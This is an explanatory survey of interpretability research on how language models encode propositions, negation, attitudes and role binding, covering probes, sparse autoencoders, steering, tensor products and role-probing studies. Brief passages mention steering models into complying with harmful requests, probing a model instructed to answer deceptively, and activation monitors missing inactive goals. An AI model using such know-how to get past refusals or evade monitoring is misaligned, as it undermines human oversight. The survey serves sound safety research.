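# How language models internally represent negation, stance and who did what to whom

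## Concepts, propositions and attitudes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Much of their progress so far concerns concepts. They can often identify a pattern of activity that goes with the Golden Gate Bridge, sadness, or unsafe code. But a sentence's meaning depends on more than the concepts in it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*, and a list of those two concepts would look the same either way.

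A list of concepts leaves out the proposition, a claim that can be true or false. On a common view, a proposition is a structure built from concepts, and the structure matters as much as the concepts. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" use the same three concepts to describe different events. They differ in role binding, the assignment of entities to places in a relation, such as the agent (the one who acts) and the patient (in the grammatical sense, the one acted on). "The doctor did not treat the nurse" keeps the concepts and roles of the first sentence but negates its claim. A readout that returns only "doctor, nurse, treat" is a bag of concepts and cannot distinguish these three sentences. Adding "not" to the bag only partly helps, because it doesn't show what is negated. In "the doctor, not the porter, treated the nurse", the doctor still treated the nurse.

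A system can have different attitudes to the same proposition. It might believe that the doctor will treat the nurse, want it to happen, or suppose it for the sake of argument. These relations to a proposition are called propositional attitudes. Credence, or degree of belief, is another, such as giving rain today a 25% chance. The broader word "stance" also covers asserting, denying and quoting, whether the attitude belongs to a speaker, a character in a story or the model itself. Safety can depend on which attitude a system has. As Chalmers points out, a system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal.

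A belief and a desire can share the same proposition. One way to distinguish them, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, is by their roles in action. Someone who desires P is inclined to do things that would help make P happen if their beliefs are correct. Someone who believes P is inclined to do things that would help get them what they want if P and their other beliefs are correct. For example, a scheduling program that believes the doctor will treat the nurse at noon gives them the room at noon and books the next visitor elsewhere, while a program that wants this to happen sends the doctor a reminder. On this account, belief and desire are defined partly in terms of each other, so a readout that identifies only the proposition doesn't show which attitude the model has toward it.

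### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the language models in this research are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token starts out as a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector. In the description that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in their survey of the field, the running vector at each token position is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions:

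h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads carry information between positions. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens so far and copies in a weighted mix of information from their positions. The MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, small networks inside each layer) work on one position at a time, transforming the information already there and often adding remembered facts. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. In "the doctor treated the nurse", the vector at "nurse" at first encodes only the word and perhaps its place in the sequence. If it later encodes that the nurse received the treatment, attention must have brought in information from earlier positions. Because each component only adds to the stream, researchers can isolate one component's contribution and study it.

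### Reading activations and changing them

Most of the basic tools assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further an activation extends along that direction. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation and list exceptions.

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from an activation vector h. To look for a representation of truth, for example, they run a model on many true and false statements, save the activations, and fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for true statements and low for false ones. They keep the classifier simple because a more flexible one might compute the answer itself from partial information in the activation, and its success would then reveal little about the model. A common check is to train the same probe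 on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its score on the real labels means little.

The **logit lens** applies the model's final matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to show which words the model would favour if the computation stopped there. It needs no training, but its results can mislead because early layers may store information in a format that doesn't suit the final matrix.

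A **sparse autoencoder (SAE)** starts without a list of concepts to look for. It is a second, small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few features out of a very large learned list. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, z holds the strength of each feature, and the second term penalises using too many features at once. People, or another model, then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The best-known example, which Chalmers discusses at length, is an SAE with 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it the model talked about the bridge obsessively.

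The other two tools change the model's computation. In **activation patching**, researchers replace some of the activations from one input with those from another and measure how the output changes. They might run a model on "the doctor treated the nurse" and on "the nurse treated the doctor", each followed by the question of who received treatment, and copy the vector at one position from the first run into the second. If the answer switches, that vector carried information the answer depends on. **Steering** replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a chosen vector and α sets the strength. Often v is the average activation on examples of some behaviour minus the average on examples without it. Researchers have made models refuse harmless requests, or comply with harmful ones, by moving activations along a single direction of this kind.

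### Information and use

These tools test for different things, and two criteria that Chalmers describes help to sort them. Philosophers have many theories of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another, but most rely on one or both of these criteria. The first is *information*, on which a state represents X when it correlates with X under the relevant conditions. For example, cells in the visual system that fire when an edge of a certain angle appears represent edges of that angle. The second is *use*, on which a state represents X when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither criterion is enough alone. Information works well for perception but poorly for abstractions such as democracy, and use leaves many cases undecided.

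A probe tests whether a network's activations contain some information, while patching and steering test whether the network uses it. Kenneth Li and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Their probes could determine from the activations whether, for instance, there was a black tile on square e4. The researchers then altered the activations so that the probe gave "white" for that square, and the network's moves changed to suit a white tile. The probe results alone would have left open the possibility that the network represented the board but didn't use that information.

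*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises another sceptical possibility, that the probe learned the task from its own training examples, so its accuracy reflects what the probe learned rather than what the model encodes. The probe may instead have found a related property that goes along with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts this worry but maintains that a successful probe still demonstrates correlational information of some kind, and that the failure of every probe one tries is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. Barez and colleagues are more cautious about failure, and consider it a misuse of probing to conclude that a property is not encoded because the probe did badly.

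Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the information a truth probe reads from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, differs from the information the model uses to answer. They told the model to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False", and used an SAE to split its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top 200 of the two rankings had only 22 features in common, though chance would give two or three. Deleting features high on both rankings flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Deleting an equal number that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features mainly affected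 the probe's own score.

Some of that contrast comes from the method, since the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. The contrast also shrank, to 12% of answers flipped against 8.5%, when they chose features on half the data and tested on the other half. Deleting the shared features didn't make the model honest either, because nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False" whatever the facts. Still, the result is evidence against using the weights of an accurate probe to infer what the model relies on.

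*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a starker case, in which a linear readout recovered the truth perfectly, yet small pushes along the fitted direction had no effect on behaviour in two of the model variants. One of these variants gave no truthful answers before the pushes, so the test could have detected only an increase, and it found none in 1,000 trials at any strength.

Interventions can also mislead. If deleting some information doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may have a second copy elsewhere. If steering works, the added vector may have disturbed several features at once and produced the behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats readout and steering together as a stricter test than either alone. Requiring both seems right as a minimum standard for saying that a model represents something.

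### Thought logging

Chalmers's larger goal is what he calls thought logging, in which a system takes the computational facts about an AI and produces a running list of its propositional attitudes. His toy log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. Each mental entry has an attitude and a proposition, with a number where one applies. A richer log would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it, so a reader could see the system's reasons.

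The philosopher David Lewis described a precursor of this idea in 1974. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and asked how one could work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts. Lewis did not regard this as a real-life task, since nobody has such knowledge of a brain. Researchers come close to having it for a neural network, because they can record every activation and rerun the same input with one number changed.

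A complete log is still impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*, which makes the list endless. One remedy is to log only *occurrent* attitudes, those active at the moment. The rest are *dispositional*, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the activations encode occurrent attitudes and the weights, the numbers fixed by training, encode dispositional ones. A monitoring tool that reads activations during a conversation could therefore work perfectly and still miss a goal that the conversation has not activated.

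Chalmers proposes "generalized" propositional attitudes, which need not be mental states, in reply to the common objection that a language model has no beliefs to log because it lacks consciousness, understanding or a mind. For example, we can plausibly say that a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70 without crediting it with a mind. In a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he calls the language models people interact with quasi-agents, with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, stresses that this is a stipulated definition, not a discovery about the models. That seems fine for safety work, because engineers can ask whether a system has the goal of disabling its monitor, and act on the answer, without first settling whether the system has a mind.

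A harder objection is that there may not be a unique log to recover. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) revives an argument from the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson. If having an attitude just means that the best overall interpretation of a system assigns it that attitude, several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit the system equally well, and the log's contents will depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. As the abstract acknowledges, the argument works only if one accepts that view of attitudes and has no strict extra constraints to add. It also seems to threaten some log entries more than others. Two interpreters could disagree about what a model ultimately wants and still agree that it represents the doctor as treating the nurse.

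The more immediate obstacles are practical. Probing and patching test one proposition at a time, and someone has to think of it first. Probes also need examples with known answers, which are easy to get for an Othello board and much harder to get for a plan to deceive. Even probes that assemble whole propositions, such as *Greg lives in Italy*, use a fixed set of names and relations. Probing has also dealt with belief-like states far more than with goals. A model's written reasoning contains full sentences that express attitudes, but it is often inaccurate about why the model answered as it did, and it leaves much out. SAEs can find things nobody thought to look for, and so can newer tools that turn activations into word lists or free text, such as the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders. But SAEs mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions. Chalmers thinks there can't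 be a separate feature for every proposition, so the activations for *Australia* and *hot* must somehow combine to represent *Australia is hot*.

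## Theory of how a vector could hold a proposition

Researchers call the assumption that concepts correspond to directions the linear representation hypothesis. As a formula, it states that an activation h is a weighted sum of concept vectors:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is the direction for one concept, and each a is the strength of that concept in the current text, which is usually zero. There can be more concepts than dimensions because a high-dimensional space has room for many directions that are almost at right angles. This is called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks.

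Under this formula, "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" both become v(doctor) + v(treat) + v(nurse), because addition ignores order. No probe could tell the sentences apart from that sum. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, make the same point with a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. Language models can usually answer who treated whom, so their activations must contain more than this sum.

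Neuroscientists studied this difficulty, which they call the binding problem, before language models existed. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) survey decades of work on it in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. In their example, a network has features for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple beside a green pear activates all four, and so does a green apple beside a red pear. Greff and colleagues want a network to keep the features of different objects apart, but also to describe the objects in a common format, so that it can compare them and apply what it has learned about one to another. Doing both is hard, because giving each object its own features would keep the objects apart but leave the network no common format for comparing them.

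### One feature per role, or an added tag

The simplest fix is to give each concept a separate vector for each role it can play. If doctor-as-agent and doctor-as-patient have different vectors, the two sentences get different sums. With 77 nouns that can each be subject or object, and five verbs, this takes 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 features. Giving each whole sentence its own feature would take 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645. With 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, the counts are 21,000 and 100 billion.

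Space is less of an obstacle than those numbers suggest. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features if at most k are active at once and a linear probe must be able to read each of them. On the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and they prove that no scheme can manage with far fewer. Because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of m, going from 21,000 features to 100 billion multiplies it by about 2.5 if k stays the same. Doubling k roughly quadruples it. If any algorithm may read the features, not only a linear probe, the requirement grows roughly in proportion to k. A better argument against a feature for every proposition is that most of the 100 billion sentences never occur in the training text, so the network would have no way to learn their features.

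Role-specific features have a milder form of this problem. If the two doctor vectors are unrelated, the network has to learn everything about doctors twice. It could avoid this by deriving both from one concept vector, using a matrix A for agents and a matrix B for patients:

h = A·v(doctor) + B·v(nurse)

Attention does something similar, since each head multiplies the information it copies by a matrix before adding it to the stream. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a sparse autoencoder trained on such sums would probably list each concept once per role, as if the copies were separate concepts. They call these copies echo features. A probe might pick up one echo while the model's behaviour depends more on another. This is conjecture, but it would explain why some directions work well for reading a property but poorly for steering it.

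Another repair leaves the concept vectors alone and adds a tag t for each role. Inside a single vector this achieves nothing, because

(v(doctor) + t(agent)) + (v(nurse) + t(patient)) = (v(nurse) + t(agent)) + (v(doctor) + t(patient))

and the tags simply join the bag. They help if the tagged vectors stay in separate places, or if the tag multiplies the concept instead of being added to it.

### Tensor products

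Paul Smolensky worked out the multiplying version in 1990, under the name of tensor product representations. It calls the content a filler and the place in the structure a role, and gives each its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, one multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which produces a grid. To represent a whole structure, one adds the grids:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Two dimensions are enough for an example that leaves out the verb. Let doctor = (1, 2), nurse = (3, 1), agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1). Binding doctor to agent gives a grid with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). Binding nurse to patient gives rows (3, −3) and (1, −1). Their sum has rows (4, −2) and (3, 1).

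Multiplying the grid by an unbinding vector u recovers a filler, where u is chosen so that u·r is 1 for the wanted role and 0 for the other. For the agent, u is (½, ½). The first row gives 4·½ − 2·½ = 1 and the second gives 3·½ + 1·½ = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for the doctor. For the patient, u is (½, −½).

| | The doctor treated the nurse | The nurse treated the doctor |
|---|---|---|
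| Plain sum of the two nouns | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Grid, first row | (4, −2) | (4, 2) |
| Grid, second row | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Unbind agent | (1, 2) = doctor | (3, 1) = nurse |
| Unbind patient | (3, 1) = nurse | (1, 2) = doctor |

With these numbers, the first column of both grids is (4, 3), which represents the concepts without their roles, and the second column represents who did what. If the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the grid would hold the agent in one column and the patient in the other.

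Exact unbinding requires linearly independent role vectors, so adding the verb as a third role would require a third role dimension. The grid also has more numbers than the vectors that went into it, which is why Wattenberg and Viégas call the plain version "a cheat". Researchers usually compress the grid into a shorter vector with a linear map and accept some error. Each filler-role product then becomes one vector in activation space, and the activation is again a sum with one term per concept-in-role. Tensor products are therefore compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, but they add the claim that the terms are built from shared filler and role vectors.

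Agent, verb and patient roles are enough for only one clause. "The doctor treated the nurse and the lawyer called the chef" has the same concepts in the same roles as "the doctor called the chef and the lawyer treated the nurse". Text with more than one clause needs either more specific roles, such as agent-of-the-first-clause, or nesting, where a whole clause fills a role in a larger structure.

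### Many positions instead of one vector

A transformer has a vector at every token position, whereas everything above assumes that one vector has to hold the whole sentence. Greff and colleagues class transformer attention as a "slot" method, which gives each object its own storage in a common format. Information about the doctor can stay at "doctor" and information about the nurse at "nurse", and the model only has to record how they are related. If the model reads from left to right, the vector at "doctor" cannot include the treatment, which comes later, but the vector at "treated" can record who did it.

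Wattenberg and Viégas describe several ways to store such a relation. One token's vector could include a pointer to another token's position. Two tokens could also share a tag, like the binding IDs researchers have found in language models. If the tags are arbitrary and change from text to text, a sparse autoencoder would find no stable feature for them. The relation can also be stored in the positions of vectors relative to each other. In BERT, an earlier language model, a fixed linear map makes the squared distance between two words' vectors approximate the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. A probe that reads one position at a time would miss a relation stored this way.

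Spreading the sentence across several vectors only partly solves the problem. To answer a question about who received treatment, the model still has to gather the relevant information into the vector at the last position, where it predicts the next word.

### Negation

Suppose that "not" is one more concept vector, n, and that a text makes two claims, with vectors p (the doctor treated the nurse) and q (the doctor called the porter), and negates one of them. The sum of the vectors is p + q + n whichever claim the text negates.

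Using a fixed vector n to represent negation is a problem even when there is only one claim to negate. If a linear truth probe with weight vector w scores true claims at +1 and false ones at −1, negation has to turn each score into the other. Adding n shifts every score by the same amount, w·n, so it can't lower the scores of true claims and raise the scores of false ones.

An operator changes the claim it applies to. In the simplest case it is a matrix N that multiplies the claim's vector. Let p = (1, 2) and q = (3, 1), and let N swap the two entries:

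- not p, and q: (2, 1) + (3, 1) = (5, 2)
- p, and not q: (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (2, 5)

The sums now differ, and applying N twice restores the original, as double negation should. Applying N to a claim flips the sign of a probe's score if its weights are (1, −1), so this probe could measure truth. A probe with weights (1, 1) could measure topic, because its score stays the same. The order of operators can also matter. If a second matrix S represents "the doctor said that" and p represents "the nurse left", then NSp represents "the doctor did not say that the nurse left" and SNp represents "the doctor said that the nurse did not leave". These two vectors generally differ, as the sentences do. A tensor product version of the same idea would bind each claim to a role such as *affirmed*, *denied* or *wanted*.

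The contrast between adding vectors and multiplying by matrices comes from Wattenberg and Viégas, who don't discuss negation. They do cite evidence that networks compute the exclusive-or of features. The truth of a sentence that may be negated is an exclusive-or, because the sentence is true if either its core claim is true or it contains the negation, but not both. A transformer has no part that multiplies an activation by a special matrix whenever "not" appears, so its attention heads and MLPs would have to produce the effect together. Researchers who study circuits for "not" try to find out how they do this.

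### Fitting tensor products to real activations

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether tensor products describe the activations of current models. They used 77 occupations and five verbs to generate every sentence of the form "the (subject) will (verb) the (object)", the 29,645 sentences counted above. They ran these through three embedding models, which turn each sentence into one vector, and three language models: Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. For the language models, they took the last layer's vector at the full stop, where earlier work had found that a sentence's content accumulates.

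For each model they then trained a small encoder on 80% of the sentences. It learned a vector for every word and every role, formed the grid T for each sentence, and predicted the activation as

ĥ = W·vec(T) + b

where vec(T) is the grid written out as one long list and W and b are also learned. On sentences held back from training, R², the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, was 0.90 to 0.94 for the embedding models and 0.64 to 0.74 for the language models.

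If activations have this form, it follows that linear probes should work. To find the subject, one subtracts b and approximately inverts W to recover the grid, multiplies by the unbinding vector for "subject", and compares the result with each word's vector. Every step is linear, so together they amount to one probe with weights

F(uᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺

where F stacks the word vectors, u is the unbinding vector, I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the approximate inverse of W. Zhang and McCoy built such probes from their encoders without training them as probes. On the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, the constructed probe picked the right subject out of 77 every time. On ModernBERT it managed 90%, against 99% for a trained probe.

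The researchers also used the encoders to calculate how an activation should change when, for example, "linguist" replaces "actor" as the subject. Patches made from these differences affected the three language models' completions almost exactly as ordinary activation patching did, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and positions. This is the paper's main evidence that the encoders found more than a correlation.

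Still, the test was easy. The encoders received sentences in a single active sentence frame, in which the subject is always the one who acts and always the second word. A vector that seems to represent "subject" could just as well represent "second word". The researchers also specified the roles in advance.

It is less clear that a word's representations in different roles share parts. The word vectors had 128 or 256 dimensions for a vocabulary of only 82 words, so an encoder could give each of the 159 concept-in-role pairs an unrelated vector. The high R² therefore supports a sum of role-specific terms, but doesn't by itself show that doctor-as-subject and doctor-as-object have anything in common. Zhang and McCoy found better evidence of shared parts in an exploratory experiment, where the encoders generalised to some word-role pairs withheld from training. The encoders missed a quarter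 to a third of the variation in the language models, and this missing variation may include whatever depends on the combination, such as what it means for a doctor in particular to help a nurse.

### Counterexamples to simple linearity

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers disagree on how to formulate the linear representation hypothesis. The counterexamples are evidence against only some versions of it. The weak version holds that networks encode some concepts as directions, and ample evidence supports this. The strong version holds that they encode all concepts this way.

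In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. A circle takes two dimensions, and they argue that this one can't be split into two independent features. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the activation to another day's place on the circle, replacing the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the other day's entire activation. They also found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle tracked continuous time.

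Later work supports the circle but not the idea that models treat it as continuous or calculate by rotating around it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations around the circle at a steady speed in an early layer and found that the model's behaviour changed in seven steps. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and an irrelevant phrase like "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving the activations partway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the same model is almost perfect at questions like "three months after June" but poor at "three months after November", where the count passes December. A model that rotated around a circle would do equally well on both. *From Data Statistics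 to Feature Geometry* adds that correlations in the training data can produce such shapes even if the model doesn't use them in a calculation.

The circles matter less for representing who did what to whom than they seem to, because a sum of circles loses order just as a sum of lines does. Engels and colleagues still regard an activation as a sum of features, although some of those features take up more than one dimension.

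Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks, an older design that squeezes the whole input into one vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks stored each symbol's place by size instead of direction. With the doctor and nurse vectors from above, storing the first word at ten times the size of the second turns "doctor, nurse" into 10·(1, 2) + (3, 1) = (13, 21) and "nurse, doctor" into (31, 12). One can read the first word off the tens digits and the second off the ones digits, but no direction isolates either word. In networks with 48 or 64 units, interventions based on this code changed the intended symbol 83% and 87% of the time, while those that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position essentially never worked. With 1,024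 units the linear interventions worked every time, so networks seem to use size when they have too few units to store each position separately.

Zhang and McCoy reply that tensor products can cover such codes. In the onion code, each role is a single number, 10 or 1, and single numbers can't be linearly independent, so a linear probe can't unbind them cleanly. They trained their own recurrent networks to reverse sequences of six numbers. In one network, a linear probe recovered the first number only 59% of the time. Yet the network still produced the right output for more than 99.9% of sequences when they replaced its state with a tensor product approximation, so the information was present in a form that the linear probe couldn't decode.

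### What theory cannot settle

Any of these codes would let a model distinguish the doctor from the nurse, so its ability to do so can't show which one it uses. Even full access to the activations may not settle the question. Earlier researchers had read the board from the Othello network with 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) instead trained a tensor product probe on the same network, with one vector per square and one per state. Both methods were 99% accurate, but the new probe had only 57.5% as many parameters. When Lee and colleagues compressed the 192 directions to the same size without using the division into squares and states, accuracy fell to 85%. The tensor product probe's vectors for neighbouring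 squares also tended to lie close together, more so than in control probes.

Edits based on either description changed the network's predicted moves with almost no errors. Lee and colleagues conclude that the separate directions can be factored into shared parts, but they decline to claim that the network itself represents the board that way. They also had to know to look for squares and states. This is harder with sentences, because a model might sort nouns by agent and patient, by grammatical subject and object, or by order of mention. These all coincide in "the doctor treated the nurse", but in "the nurse was treated by the doctor", the doctor is still the agent while the nurse is the subject and is mentioned first. It takes an experiment to find out which distinction the model follows.

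## Similarity and probing studies of who did what to whom

Active and passive sentences help to separate roles from grammar and word order. "The panther was punched by the tiger" keeps the roles of "the tiger punched the panther" but changes the subject and the order of the nouns. "The panther punched the tiger" keeps the grammar of the original but reverses who did what. A model's representation of the original should resemble that of the passive if it mostly reflects roles, and that of the reversed sentence if it mostly reflects grammar.

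In two papers from 2019, Ian Tenney and colleagues probed BERT and other models of the time for several kinds of sentence structure, and found information about roles. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, object that tests of this kind often take their sentences from natural text, where a probe can guess many roles from plausibility. If a sentence mentions a boy, a ball and kicking, the boy almost certainly did the kicking, so a probe can work out the roles just from which concepts appear. They therefore used reversible sentences, in which either participant could equally well have done the action.

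### Similarity between whole sentences

Denning and colleagues started with 94 active sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", and wrote four variants of each. They ran these through BERT and GPT-2 Small, which have a little over 100 million parameters each, and through Llama 2 and Persimmon, which have 7 and 8 billion. BERT was trained to fill in missing words and processes text in both directions, while the other three were trained to predict the next word and process text from left to right. The researchers represented each sentence by the activation at its full stop or, in BERT, at a special token that stands for the whole text. They measured how similar each variant's vector was to the original's. They also asked people to rate the similarity of the same kinds of pairs from 1 to 100, and analysed ratings from 117 participants.

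| Variant of "the lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Rank by similarity, all four models | Rank by similarity, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | Reversed | 1 | 3 (tied) |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | 2 | 1 (tied) |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | 3 | 1 (tied) |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed | 4 | 3 (tied) |

People judged similarity by who did what to whom. They rated the passive about as close to the original as the version with synonyms, and did not rate the reversal as any closer for sharing the original's words and grammar. In all four models, the reversal was closer to the original than the passive was. The 95% confidence interval for how often this happens in a set of sentences was 77% to 91% for Llama 2, and its lower bound was at least 87% for the other three. The ranking comes from the last layer, but the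 main result held across layers and when the researchers averaged over all the tokens in a sentence.

Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences these representations more than roles do. Some of the effect may come from word overlap. The reversal has the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by", so even a bag-of-words comparison would rank the reversal as most similar to the original. The models also ranked the synonym version low, which suggests that shared words strongly affect the rankings.

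The measure was cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity compares all of the information in two vectors at once, so the largest differences affect it most. Suppose that a sentence's vector has only two numbers. The first is 3 for an active sentence and −3 for a passive one, and the second is 1 if the lawyer did the saving and −1 if the author did. "The lawyer saved the author" is then (3, 1), "The author saved the lawyer" is (3, −1), and "The author was saved by the lawyer" is (−3, 1). The first sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the second, which reverses the roles, and −0.8 with the third, which keeps them. These scores could suggest that the model doesn't represent roles, yet a probe that uses only the second number would identify them correctly every time. Cosine similarity can show that roles make up a small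 part of the representation, but not that they are missing.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers asked people to rate how similar the sentences were but only measured the models' activations. They avoided questioning the models because a model might fail a direct question by misunderstanding it. Still, the human ratings are answers, and nobody would expect the overall activity of a human brain to match them closely.

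### Looking for roles in part of the activations

In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues tested whether any subset of a layer's units contained the roles. They could no longer use simple actives and passives, because a classifier could learn the shortcut that the roles match if the nouns come in opposite orders and only one sentence contains "by". They instead wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, including "the man gave the woman the milk", "the milk was given to the woman by the man" and "it was the woman who the man gave the milk to". Each construction appeared with both assignments of roles.

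They first repeated the similarity test. In GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, sentences with matching roles were more similar than sentences with opposite roles when the two constructions differed in one grammatical feature. When they differed in two or three, matching roles made no difference or, in GPT-2, were associated with lower similarity. In BERT, sentences with matching roles were not significantly more similar, however many features differed. People rated the matching pairs as more similar whether one, two or three features differed, although the effect was weaker than for the simple sentences. About 70% of people did so for pairs that differed in one or two features.

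The researchers then subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's and trained a linear classifier to tell from the difference whether the roles matched. They trained it on ten of the twelve constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible choices of two. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged somewhere between 59% and 67%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which two constructions were held out. What the classifier learned from that layer therefore did not transfer reliably to new constructions.

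This is weaker evidence of absence than it looks, because a linear classifier is poorly suited to judging whether two sentences match. Suppose some direction gives +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. The difference between two sentences is then 0 if their roles match and +2 or −2 if they don't, so no single cut-off separates matches from mismatches. The very high scores on some splits show that the task wasn't impossible, but a probe trained to identify the giver in one sentence would have been solving an easier problem and might have found more.

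Attention gave a much clearer result. For each of BERT's 144 attention heads, Denning and colleagues recorded how strongly the main words in a sentence attended to one another, and trained classifiers on pairs of these records. The best head reached 79% on new constructions, and did about as well whether the constructions differed in three features or none. In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient, and the patient attended more to the agent than the agent did to the patient. This held in most constructions, wherever the nouns stood. The researchers could run this test only on BERT, since words in the other models can't attend to later words. They didn't test whether BERT's predictions depend on these heads.

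It is odd that attention heads track roles while hidden units lack them, because a head computes its attention weights from the hidden vectors. If a head favours the agent in many constructions, the vectors at the verb and the nouns must contain the information it uses, perhaps only in how two of them match. The classifier for hidden units would have missed this information because it read a single vector for the whole sentence. BERT may therefore work out the roles and keep them at the individual words, without copying much of that information into its vector for the whole sentence.

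All four models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the researchers chose versions trained only to predict words. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones, but even the largest had only 8 billion parameters.

### Role information from pretraining

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked how much a model learns about roles from predicting text, before it is trained on roles directly. They trained four models from scratch on Wikipedia articles, ranging from 0.4 million to 57 million parameters, not counting the input word vectors. They then gave the models a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?", and used a linear layer to mark where the answer begins and ends in the sentence. The score is F1, which measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones, and a perfect score is 100.

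In the main test, they froze the pretrained transformer and trained only the linear layer and the word vectors. For comparison, they did the same with a transformer with random weights, and they also fine-tuned whole models. They argue that the word vectors had to stay trainable because the input uses a separator that the models had never seen in that role. But training the word vectors gives the probe many extra parameters to learn the task with. In a stricter control, they froze every word vector except the separator's.

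| Transformer parameters | Random, frozen | Pretrained, frozen | Fully fine-tuned | Gain from pretraining in the stricter control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | −0.5 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | +0.5 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | +2.7 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | +3.6 |

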